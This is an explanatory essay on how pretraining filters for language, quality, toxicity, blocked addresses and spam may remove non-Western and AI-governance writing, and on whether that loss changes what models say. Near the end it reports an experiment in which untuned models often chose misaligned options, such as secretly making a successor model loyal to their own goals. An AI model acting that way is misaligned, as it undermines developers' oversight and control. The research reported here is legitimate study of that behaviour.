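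A good Hindi page would fail the common-word test unless someone translated the word list. Hindi sentences traditionally end with a vertical bar (।), so a program that recognises only English punctuation would find no complete sentences on many pages. Some common text-processing tools also don't treat Hindi vowel signs as letters. They can split नीति, the word for "policy", into two consonants, which makes Hindi words look much shorter than they are.

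Amharic, Ethiopia's working language, ends sentences with four dots (።). Its script usually combines a consonant and a vowel in one character, and the word for "law", ሕግ, has two. A line that takes 40 characters in Latin letters might take about 25 in Amharic script, so the rule against short lines could count it as a fragment.

Thai puts no spaces between words and usually no mark at the end of a sentence. A program that splits Thai text at the spaces gets whole phrases, which are far longer than the ten-character limit. An essay on AI law by a Thai judge would therefore fail for exceeding the limit, as a page of computer code would.

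These failures follow from the rules and the scripts, but no known study counts how many pages in these languages developers have lost as a result. Some developers know about the problem and avoid it. For mC4, Google dropped the final punctuation rule it had used for English and instead required at least three lines of 200 characters or more. The new rule works for more scripts but tends to remove short news items and lists of recommendations.

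FineWeb2 adjusts its filtering rules for each language. Penedo and colleagues collected programs that split text into words in many languages. When a language had no such program, they used the program for a closely related language. They also built a list of common words for each language by counting how often words occur. At first, English words topped the lists for some languages because their Wikipedias contain so much English.

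They compared several methods of choosing thresholds by training 207 small models in nine languages, including Hindi, Thai and Swahili but not Amharic. The best method varied by rule. For FineWeb's punctuation and line-length rules, they set each threshold to remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. For Gopher's tests of words and length, they set it to remove the same share of text as the English threshold removes from English text. For repetition, they measured how many standard deviations the English threshold lies from the English average, then set the other language's threshold the same number of standard deviations from its own average.

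Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages tested. In some languages, though, a dataset made by specialists in that language produced better models than FineWeb2.

Using Wikipedia as the reference solves the problem of scripts, but it favors pages laid out like Wikipedia articles. For languages that have no Wikipedia, Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID's training text, which for many small languages is mostly the Bible. The Bible has long runs of complete sentences, which policy briefs often lack. The adjusted rules may therefore suit policy briefs least in the languages with the fewest pages, though nobody has checked this.

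### Whose idea of quality?

Quality classifiers now exist for many languages too. FineWeb2-HQ is a selection of pages from FineWeb2 in 20 languages. Like FineWeb-Edu, it scores pages using their embeddings, but its small classifier learns to separate good examples from random FineWeb2 pages instead of predicting ratings. For widely used languages, FineWeb2-HQ keeps the top 10% of pages.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested whether one classifier could serve many languages. They trained models with a billion parameters on differently filtered text and compared their average scores, in percent, on sets of standard tests:

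| Language | No quality filter | Classifier trained on that language | Classifier trained on many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |

The gains are modest, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing only the random sample used to train the classifier moved the French result by 0.8 points.

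A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples ranked French pages much as the French classifier did. The French model trained on the pages this classifier selected scored 41.5%, higher than the one trained on the French classifier's selection. The classifiers may have learned features that good writing shares across languages, but Turki and colleagues caution that they may instead have learned shared formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or of questions and answers.

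The reference examples make the second reading plausible. They include answers written for chatbots and a translated version of the MMLU test, which has sections on American history and law. Turki and colleagues added Wikipedia text and conversations with GPT-4. If classifiers in several languages learn from translations of the same American exam, they will tend to agree with each other even if their shared standard is narrow.

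The collection isn't wholly American, however. Aya, another of the sources, contains examples written by speakers of many languages, and Include takes its questions from local exams in 44 languages. So the classifiers do apply a particular standard of quality, but it reflects exams, encyclopedias and chatbots more than any one country. An Arabic encyclopedia entry on data protection would probably score well, and an Arabic newspaper column attacking foreign AI companies less well. An English column would have the same disadvantage.

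Some of the tests Turki and colleagues used to measure success, such as Include and versions of MMLU, overlap with the reference examples. The classifiers may therefore raise scores partly by choosing pages that look like the tests.

A looser filter may preserve more local knowledge. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of French pages instead of 10%, the average score rose from 40.6% to 42.1%, and the score on Include's local exam questions from 42.2% to 47.3%. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the stricter filter discarded pages with regional knowledge that the general tests barely measure.

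Arabic has less text to choose from, so FineWeb2-HQ keeps 56% of it. Turki and colleagues tried keeping only 10% and repeating the selected text ten times to make up the volume. With the multilingual classifier, the average score fell from 37.6% to 37.0%. The fall could come from the repetition as much as from the stricter selection, and it isn't much larger than the 0.3 points that chance alone produced. Still, having fewer pages can protect a language from the strictest filtering, since an unusual Arabic essay is far more likely to survive at 56% than an equally unusual Chinese one at 10%.

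### When the language is large

Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese differ from Mauritian Creole because governments, newspapers and universities publish a great deal in them about controlling AI, and detectors recognise them fairly reliably. GlotLID averaged 91.6 on 76 widely supported languages across the six test sets that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined.

Arabic is a partial exception because it has many regional forms. Even the human labellers of CommonLID often disagreed about whether a line was Standard Arabic or a dialect such as Egyptian. FineWeb2 stores Standard Arabic and the dialects separately. Ministries write in Standard Arabic, but people often argue online in dialect, so a developer who took only the Standard Arabic collection could lose some of the criticism of official positions while keeping the positions themselves.

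For the large languages, the final mix of training data may matter more than any filter. Few developers publish the share of each language, but Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3's training data was roughly 50% general-knowledge text, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Newer models may differ a lot, and Chinese developers have a reason to include more Chinese.

A rough calculation shows how much these weights can affect a language's share of the training data. Portuguese has about 2% of Common Crawl's pages and English about 40%, a ratio of 1 to 20. If a filter kept Portuguese pages half as often as English ones, the ratio would become 1 to 40. Now suppose the filters treat both languages equally, but the developer uses Llama 3's proportions, the general-knowledge text is all English, and the multilingual 8% is divided according to each language's share of the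 non-English web. Portuguese would then make up about 0.27% of the mix, and the ratio would be almost 1 to 190, a disparity that an audit of the filters would not reveal.

Developers can also increase the share of languages with less text. A common method is to raise each language's share to a power below 1 and rescale the results. Kwon and colleagues used a power of 0.3 to balance the training data for their detectors. With the shares above, that power would produce a mix with only about two and a half times as much English as Portuguese.

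The method works less well for small languages because it relies on repetition. Swahili makes up 0.01% of pages, so to reach its new share, a developer would have to repeat each Swahili page more than 300 times as often as each English page. In many smaller languages, the repeated text would mostly be the Bible and Wikipedia. Portuguese has enough pages that a developer could give Brazil's debate over its AI bill several times more weight with little or no repetition.

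## Word lists, toxicity filters and spam rules

Filters can reject even a page in fluent English or Portuguese because of a single word, its web address or the way its lines end. Developers use these filters mainly against pornography, abuse and spam, with good reason. *What's in the Box?* found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl even after filtering. But most of these filters ignore why a page uses a crude word or repeats a phrase, so they can reject writing about AI policy that needs to do either.

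### How one word removes a page

The best-known word list in pretraining came from the stock-image company Shutterstock. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used the list to keep bad words out of its autocomplete and recommendations. Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective and says it varies between cultures. A wrongly blocked search suggestion does little harm, since the user only has to type a few more characters. Google's researchers used the same list for C4 and deleted every page that contained any word on it.

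Suppose the Nairobi policy institute publishes a report on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, arguing that Kenyan courts should be able to fine foreign app companies. C4's filter would drop the whole report if it contained "sex" or "porn", which are both on its word list. The report would almost certainly use one of them, if only in the name of an offence or the title of a source. The filter would also drop a British charity's report on the same subject, so its direct effect is to remove a topic. But if the argument about foreign companies appeared mainly in reports like the Kenyan one, the filter would remove much of that viewpoint too.

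Long documents are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If each 400-word stretch of ordinary policy prose had a 2% chance of containing one, the filter would remove a 400-word news item 2% of the time and an 8,000-word report about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). The figures in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* fit this pattern. The word list removed about 8% of C4's pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), so the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

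Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by their wording. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics, and the removed pages included legislative debates on same-sex marriage. Mentions of sexual orientation were more closely associated with removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. A Ugandan rights group's report on how police might use facial recognition against gay people would be an obvious candidate for removal.

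### Whose English C4's list removed

Dodge and colleagues also examined whose English the list removed. They used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, that links words to the racial and ethnic make-up of the American places where people used them. The model estimates the probability that a page belongs to each of four varieties of English, and the researchers assigned each page to the most likely one.

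The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in a residual category. The model that classified the dialects was trained on casual tweets, so swearing or sexual slang could make a page look more like one of the minority varieties while also triggering the word list. This may account for some of the difference, but a gap this large is still hard to dismiss.

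The study doesn't show what happened to Nigerian, Kenyan or Indian English, because the model had no categories for them. The model would probably have classified a formal article from Lagos as White-aligned, as it did 97.8% of the pages that C4 kept. The study is good evidence that a word list can remove some communities' writing much more often than others', but it offers almost no evidence about countries outside the United States.

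C4 was built from a 2019 crawl, but its method is still in use. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers followed C4 in removing pages with toxic words from part of their web data. A less strict method is to measure the share of a page's words that appear on a list. For *CulturaX*, a dataset covering 167 languages, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with separate lists for each language, some from personal GitHub accounts, and removed pages whose share was above the 90th percentile. One use of "porn" in 8,000 words is a tiny share. But in a language where fewer than a tenth of pages contain any listed word, the 90th percentile is zero, so a single listed word is enough to remove a page, as in C4.

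### Blocked addresses

Filtering by address list removes every listed website, regardless of what its pages contain. Many developers use UT1, a list from the University of Toulouse. Schools usually use it to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022). Its adult section had about 3.7 million entries, added by people and automatic programs.

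Abadji and colleagues checked the first 100 French pages that the adult list had flagged. They judged 77 to be sexually explicit and 23 to be wrongly flagged, including two from LGBTQI+ sites. They suspected that most of the wrongly listed addresses had once belonged to adult sites. If so, a small campaign group that buys a lapsed address could unknowingly inherit the block, and all its pages would be missing from the training text.

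Developers correct some mistakes, but mostly on large sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an English dataset for Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi. Its developers started with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, which matched 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages. They inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches and removed harmless ones, such as blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, from the list. This recovered a lot of text with little effort, but a policy institute's 300-page site would not have been inspected if it had been wrongly listed.

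*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) combines the Toulouse list with extra tests for Japanese sites. It acknowledges that its own list includes many harmless sites, because its developers preferred to block too much rather than too little.

RefinedWeb also checks the words in a page's web address. One match with a word such as "porn" is enough to ban the page, while milder words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" require two matches. The developers chose the two-match rule partly to protect medical and legal pages. These rules would ban an article whose address ended in "deepfake-porn-bill" but allow the same article if its address ended in "deepfake-abuse-bill". Web addresses often copy headlines, so whether an article is banned could depend on how an editor worded its headline.

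URL filters remove little text overall. In *FLUX* (2026), which used a sample from a 2025 crawl, the Toulouse blocklist removed 0.26% of tokens, and filters that check for words in URLs removed about 0.08%. Losses this small can't explain much of the imbalance between countries, although the filters remove all the text from any site they block.

No known study shows whether spam or address lists remove a larger share of websites in Africa, Asia or Latin America than of Western ones. The closest evidence compares languages. The Toulouse list removed about 0.30% of English pages, 0.25% of Hindi, 0.20% of Spanish and Portuguese, 0.17% of Arabic and 0.06% of Indonesian, based on the page counts Nguyen and colleagues give before and after they applied it. These figures show no sign of a bias against non-Western languages. But part of the data had already been through an earlier version of the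 list, and a low figure may only mean that the list covers few sites in that language. The comparison also can't separate Brazil from Portugal, or English pages in Nairobi from those in London.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a whole sentence or page, so it can in principle distinguish an insult from a report about insults. Developers usually train one on comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, then choose a score above which text counts as toxic. The classifier for Dolma, an open English dataset, was trained on Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled online comments.

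Toxicity classifiers trained on comments may flag testimony that quotes abuse. If a Kenyan content moderator quotes the threats and slurs she had to review, a filter may remove her account, though it would pass an official statement that "workers encountered distressing material." This is an inference from how the classifiers learn, as nobody seems to have tested them on moderators' accounts.

*What Are They Filtering Out?*, by Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier, compared several harm filters on English text from Common Crawl. The filters often flagged different sentences. The Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences. A program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, including only 36% of those the Dolma classifier flagged.

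The comparison also measured how often each filter removed mentions of named people, grouped by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group includes some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, so it isn't limited to people from the Global South.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
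| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Shutterstock's list removed mentions of Western people more often than mentions of post-colonial people, and the slur list did the reverse. The ratios of post-colonial to Western retention are all close to 1. For example, the slur list kept 99.1% of mentions of post-colonial women and 99.5% of mentions of Western women, a ratio of 0.996. Gender made a larger difference than origin with Shutterstock's list and Dolma's classifier, partly because pornographic actors were the occupation removed most often among Western women.

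The words that triggered the lists are more worrying for governance writing. Shutterstock's most frequent matches included "sex" and "porn", but also "dick", which is also a man's name. Hatebase's most frequent match was "slave", and "blacks" was in its top five. An African essay comparing data extraction with the slave trade would be hard to write without "slave", while a European essay on product liability wouldn't need the word. If a developer applied Hatebase to whole pages, as C4's developers did with Shutterstock's list, the filter could make one kind of argument rarer without removing many African pages, though nobody has measured this either.

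### Numbered clauses and repeated pages

Spam rules test a page's form. A statute contains little that would trigger a toxicity filter, but its short lines and repeated phrases can resemble spam. Whether it is filtered out depends on which developer's rules are used.

C4's rules delete each line that doesn't end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. Suppose an AI law says "A company shall not use an AI system to:" and then lists six banned practices, the first five ending in semicolons. C4 would keep the page but reduce this passage to "(f) infer a worker's emotions.", which no longer states a ban. C4 also discards pages with fewer than five sentences, so a short decree might disappear. FineWeb's rule is less damaging to statutes because it filters pages by the share of lines that end in punctuation and doesn't change the text of pages that pass.

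The Gopher rules are stricter about repetition. They drop a page if repeated five-word sequences account for more than 15% of its characters. This catches pages that repeat an advertising slogan, but it can also remove laws, because legal drafters repeat phrases deliberately to avoid ambiguity. A 10,000-word law that used the phrase "the developer of a high-risk artificial intelligence system" 180 times would fail, since the phrase would make up about 18% of its characters. Clause numbers are less of a problem, because the rules require 80% of a page's words to contain a letter, and almost any statute would meet that threshold.

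RefinedWeb also marks lines that are mostly capitals, contain only digits or consist of a single word, and discards the whole page if those lines hold more than 5% of its words. In a 4,000-word law with 50 articles, each under a six-word heading in capitals, the headings would make up 7.5% of the words, so the page would be discarded, while the same law with lower-case headings would pass. Countries lay out laws differently, so this rule could accidentally favour one country's statutes over another's, but no study seems to have compared how often this happens. Lucy and colleagues found higher removal rates for Asian websites under the Gopher rules, but those rates cover all kinds of pages and don't show what happens to laws.

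A ministry statement that appears on forty regional websites has a better chance, because deduplication would still keep one copy. Revised drafts can cause a more serious loss. RefinedWeb represents each page with 9,000 numbers calculated from its five-token sequences, and compares them in 450 groups of 20. The chance that it treats two pages as duplicates is

P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

where s is the overlap between the pages, meaning the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. The chance is under 2% at an overlap of 0.6, 76% at 0.75 and more than 99% at 0.8. If a committee rewrites the most disputed tenth of an AI bill and leaves the rest alone, the overlap is about 0.82 (0.9/1.1), so the filter would almost certainly treat the old and new drafts as copies and keep one at random. A model could then learn the government's first proposal without the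 changes that unions or civil-society groups had won.

RefinedWeb also removes passages of more than 50 tokens that recur word for word in other documents. This removes cookie notices and licences, but it could also remove a clause of Brazil's bill from commentaries that quote it, so that a criticism of the clause would appear without its text.

Its developers chose simple rules and avoided machine-learned filters, except for language identification, because they worried that learned filters would introduce further bias. Anyone can read a simple rule and work out why a page failed. But as the statute examples suggest, a rule that is easy to inspect can still treat some kinds of writing badly.

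### What developers say they do

Outsiders can inspect a filter only if its developer describes it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted their approaches to harmful text into eight types. Three of these work by choosing good sources or favouring text that resembles them. The others are more directly about harm:

| Approach | Models whose reports describe it |
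|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi-Lightning |
| Word lists or other rules | T5 (trained on C4), Falcon, Gemma |
| Blocked addresses | Falcon |
| People help choose or check the data | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| The developer's own safety policy | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5, RedPajama-INCITE |

The survey found no description of a harm filter for ten other models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, though their developers may have used one. Gemma's report mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but not in enough detail to reproduce them. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, so the survey is weak evidence about the filters used for today's leading models.

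In the survey's experiments, a quality filter trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's removed about 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. A developer who wants to remove abuse therefore has a reason to use a harm filter as well as a quality filter, which gives an unusual page more chances to be removed.

### The 2026 audit

The most recent evidence on harm filters and region comes from a June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues. They ran four filters on the sentences in 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot: Shutterstock's list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also tested three guardrails, models that screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from a group of academic researchers.

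The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning people or countries from each of six regions. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of the sentences for every region.

| Region mentioned | Shutterstock's list | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
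| Northern America | 64.7% | 6.7% | 22.4% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 61.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Southern Asia | 43.4% | 1.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% | 23.1% | 32.1% |
| Western Asia | 34.6% | 15.8% | 29.8% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 38.7% |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so a high rate doesn't mean that Shutterstock's list removes nearly everything about Central America. Suppose that 10,000 sentences mention Central Americans, the filters flag 200 of them, and Shutterstock's list flags 199 of those 200. The audit's method would give a rate of 99.5%, although the list flagged only about 2% of all the sentences.

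The figure shows that when a filter flagged a sentence mentioning Central Americans, the cause was almost always a word on Shutterstock's list. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. This may be because many of them came from pornographic sites, which often label people by nationality. The guardrails' high rates would fit this explanation, but the audit doesn't establish it.

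Flagging rates don't divide neatly between the West and everywhere else. All three guardrails flagged mentions of Western Asia, which includes Turkey and the Gulf states, significantly less often than average, much as they did mentions of Western Europe. Shutterstock's list flagged a larger share of mentions for Northern America than for Southern Asia. No African, South American or South-East Asian region had the 50 sentences needed for inclusion, so the audit doesn't cover most of the regions whose perspectives on AI people worry about losing.

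The audit also counted mentions of people regardless of who wrote them, so a sentence about Guatemalans might have come from a Guatemalan newspaper, an American senator or an advertisement.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. Their reasons often included the loss of practical information or of a political viewpoint, and sometimes of first-person testimony. This suggests that filters remove a lot of text that a thoughtful reader would keep, but the percentages don't apply to flagged text in general. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these were probably harder to judge than ordinary pornography or abuse. The students gave the same verdict 85% of the time, which is only moderate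 agreement after correcting for chance. People from the communities mentioned might have judged differently.

Guardrails can also flag text for its political content, which the four filters aren't designed to do. Of the sentences that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe but no filter had flagged, 22.8% were on "politically sensitive" topics. An argument about who should control a country's AI could plausibly fall into that category. But guardrails normally screen conversations, so they would block the argument there and leave it in the training text.

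## Whether the loss changes what models say about AI

Removing a page from the training text may not change any of a model's answers. For filtering to affect what people read about AI, the loss first has to make a model less able to describe some position. The model then has to mention or favour that position less when nobody asks about it. Finally, the difference has to remain after post-training, and despite web search and the way users word their questions.

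Filtering can change a model's answers by more or less than it changes the training text. Suppose a model usually answers "What are the main risks of AI?" with a list of five, and dependence on foreign technology is the fifth most common risk in its training text. If filters halve the number of pages about dependence and it falls to sixth place, it may disappear from the answer. If it had been the most common risk by a wide margin, halving those pages might change nothing. A retention ratio of 0.5 is therefore not enough to predict how much the answers will change.

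No known study traces AI governance writing all the way from pretraining filters to what models say about AI. The evidence for each step comes mostly from other subjects, such as national values, Chinese politics and photographs of landmarks, so applying it to AI policy involves some guesswork.

### From rarer text to weaker knowledge

Models seem to know less about societies whose languages are rare online. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, social and political attitudes. They asked the questions in each country's language and told the models to answer as one of its citizens. They counted an answer as an error if it was at least 50% away from the real average. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher in the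 languages with the least web text than in those with the most. A language's share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's performance and 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's.

These are correlations across only 21 pairs of countries and languages, and the method may exaggerate them. Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin, which has far more web text than Hausa or Shona but had an unusually high error rate. The margin they allow before counting an error also grows with the true answer, so on a ten-point scale, a guess of 3 is an error if the average is 2, but a guess of 5 isn't if the average is 8. Despite the fall from 72% to 44%, GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor in some widely used languages, notably American English. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times.

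*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested four models' knowledge of AI governance and found, surprisingly, that they were most accurate about Africa. Hung asked the models 35,880 questions about 18 statistics, such as a country's number of AI publications or AI laws, for years between 2010 and 2023. The models, which anyone can download, were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3-0324. All four date from 2025, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have since released newer ones. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the true figure. The models were right 35.1% of the time for Africa, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia, 24.4% for Europe and 23.5% for Oceania.

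Hung suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers, and doesn't conclude that the models know Africa best. For example, if a poor country produced 44 AI papers, a model's answer of 40 counts as right, but if the United States produced 15,000, an answer of 12,000 counts as wrong. However, the first answer is 9% too low and the second is 20% too low, so the example compares a good guess with a worse one. A guess of 13,650 for the United States, also 9% too low, would have counted as right.

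Zeros better explain how the margin could help. One statistic is the number of AI laws a country enacted in 2023, which was zero for most countries. Suppose that nine of ten African countries enacted none, compared with five of ten European ones. A model that always answered "zero" would score 90% for Africa and 50% for Europe. Small numbers above zero have the opposite effect, because the only whole number within 10% of 4 is 4 itself.

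The data are also uneven. The statistics on the computing power and size of AI models cover at most 25 countries, mostly rich ones, and the four models got only 1.8% of those questions right. They got 42.2% right on regulation, which includes the easy yes-or-no question of whether a country has published an AI strategy. Suppose a model gets half of the easy questions and a tenth of the hard ones right, regardless of the country. If 60 of 100 questions about Africa are easy, but only 40 of 100 about Europe, it will score 34% for Africa and 26% for Europe. These scores look much like the real ones, even though the hypothetical model has no regional bias.

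Hung's statistical analysis adjusted for the broad theme of each question and still found fewer wrong figures for Africa. But each theme mixes easy and hard statistics that cover different countries, so models with these scores could have learned less about Africa than about other regions, or just as much. Even a perfect score would only show that a model had learned facts about Kenya. A model could learn how many AI papers Kenyans published in 2019 from training data that contained no Kenyan argument about who should control AI.

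His earlier study, *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), seemed to find the expected gap, but it is weaker evidence. He asked Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, for eight statistics about each of 213 countries and territories. The model gave a number in 11.4% of its 1,704 answers, and nobody checked whether the numbers were correct. Ten of the 30 places with the most "don't know" answers were in sub-Saharan Africa and none were in Western Europe. But the questions were about 2025, after the model's release, so "don't know" was the right answer. The rankings are also unstable because they rest on only eight questions per place. Angola, for example, is among the 30 places with the most "don't know" answers and the 20 with the most numerical answers.

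### From training text to behaviour

Researchers can test whether training text causes a model's behavior by training several models that differ only in that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with writing about AI. They trained English-language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which cut about 9% of the text, and repeated other pages to fill the gap. Two more models got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

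The researchers then described situations to each model and gave it two choices for each. In one situation, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often the models, before any post-training, chose the "misaligned" option, which served the AI's own interests against people's wishes. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

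| Writing about AI in the training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly influenced how these models behaved when they played the role of an AI. Filtering that text out also changed the answers, by 14 points in the first set and 18 in the second. This supports the middle of the chain, but the questions were about how an AI should act, not about who should regulate it. A model could learn to accept being switched off and still recommend European-style rules to every country. Tice and colleagues also didn't vary where the writing came from, so the experiment can't show whether an African article has a different effect from an American one.

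The amounts of text were also much larger than any plausible loss of non-Western governance writing. The extra documents in the main training stage came to 5 billion tokens, equal to a million policy reports of 5,000 tokens each. A filter that discarded half of Kenya's articles on AI law would remove far less. Adding good examples worked much better than removing AI discussion. If the same is true of governance writing, a developer who wants African arguments in a model's answers might achieve more by adding them to the training data than by loosening a filter.

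A smaller amount of text can shift a model's political answers, at least in a language that was rare in its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model trained on little Chinese. They used three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

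One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described China as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news denied that it was an autocracy and described it as a "people's democracy". The method probably overstates the effect these articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model read them last and had been trained on little other Chinese text. But the scripted and unscripted news were both in Chinese and covered similar events, so the difference between those two models came from how the articles presented the events, which is close to what people mean by a viewpoint.

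A lot of official writing also gets through filters. CulturaX had already been through blocklists and word filters, yet Waight and colleagues found that about 3.1 million documents in its Chinese part, or 1.64%, shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. If writing about AI governance follows the same pattern, a model might learn the Chinese government's position on AI much better than the positions of its domestic critics.

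### An English-only filter, tested on images

The closest thing to a direct test of a filter comes from models that match pictures with captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained versions of one such model, Google's SigLIP, on three collections of captioned images from the web. The first contained only images with English captions, which was the usual practice. The second included captions in every language, and the third had the same images as the second with all the captions translated into English. They trained each version on 10 billion examples, so none had an advantage in quantity, and did this three times per version to check for chance differences.

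| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five non-Western languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only filter made the models worse at recognising images from the rest of the world, even though it raised their scores on the test that developers usually report. One English-only model mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto. The filter also widened the gap in accuracy between pictures from the richest and poorest homes from 27.4 points to 32.5. Developers who choose text filters by general benchmark scores could miss similar losses.

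The landmark result, though, probably applies best to ideas with few Western substitutes, such as Ubuntu. A model can learn much of what is in Brazil's AI bill from European writing, but it can't learn what the Milad Tower looks like from photographs of Canada. The filter was also unusually blunt, since it removed every caption that wasn't in English.

A filter can favour English even if it has no explicit rule about language. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) notes that a filter which is itself a trained model will tend to prefer English captions if it learned mostly from English. The study translated every caption in a collection of 128 million into English and ran the filter again, to separate the content of the images from the language of their captions. Nobody seems to have tried this with governance writing, though it would be easy to test whether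 a quality classifier scores a Swahili article higher after it is translated into English.

### Whose views come first

When a question doesn't mention a country, models tend to give answers closer to opinion in some countries than in others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and included DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have successors. Each model estimated what share of people would choose each option, and the researchers compared its estimates with the real responses from 66 countries and regions:

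score = 1 − (average distance between the two sets of answers) / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale for the two sets to match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.89 for Chile and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar. On a question with four options, a score of 0.90 means answers are off by about a third of a step on average, and 0.79 means about two-thirds of a step.

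The pattern doesn't neatly separate the West from everyone else. DeepSeek-R1 was also close to opinion in Mongolia. Although it is a Chinese model, it was no closer to Chinese opinion than American models were. This may be because developers in both countries train on much the same web text or post-train their models on similar examples, but the survey comparison can't show which.

Liu and colleagues found that asking in the local language instead of English brought a model's answers closer to local opinion in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, which covered ten countries, eight languages, three prompt styles and eight models. The typical change was small. For China, the average score across models rose from 0.81 to 0.84. All eight languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese, have plenty of web text, and none is African, so asking in Swahili might not bring the same improvement.

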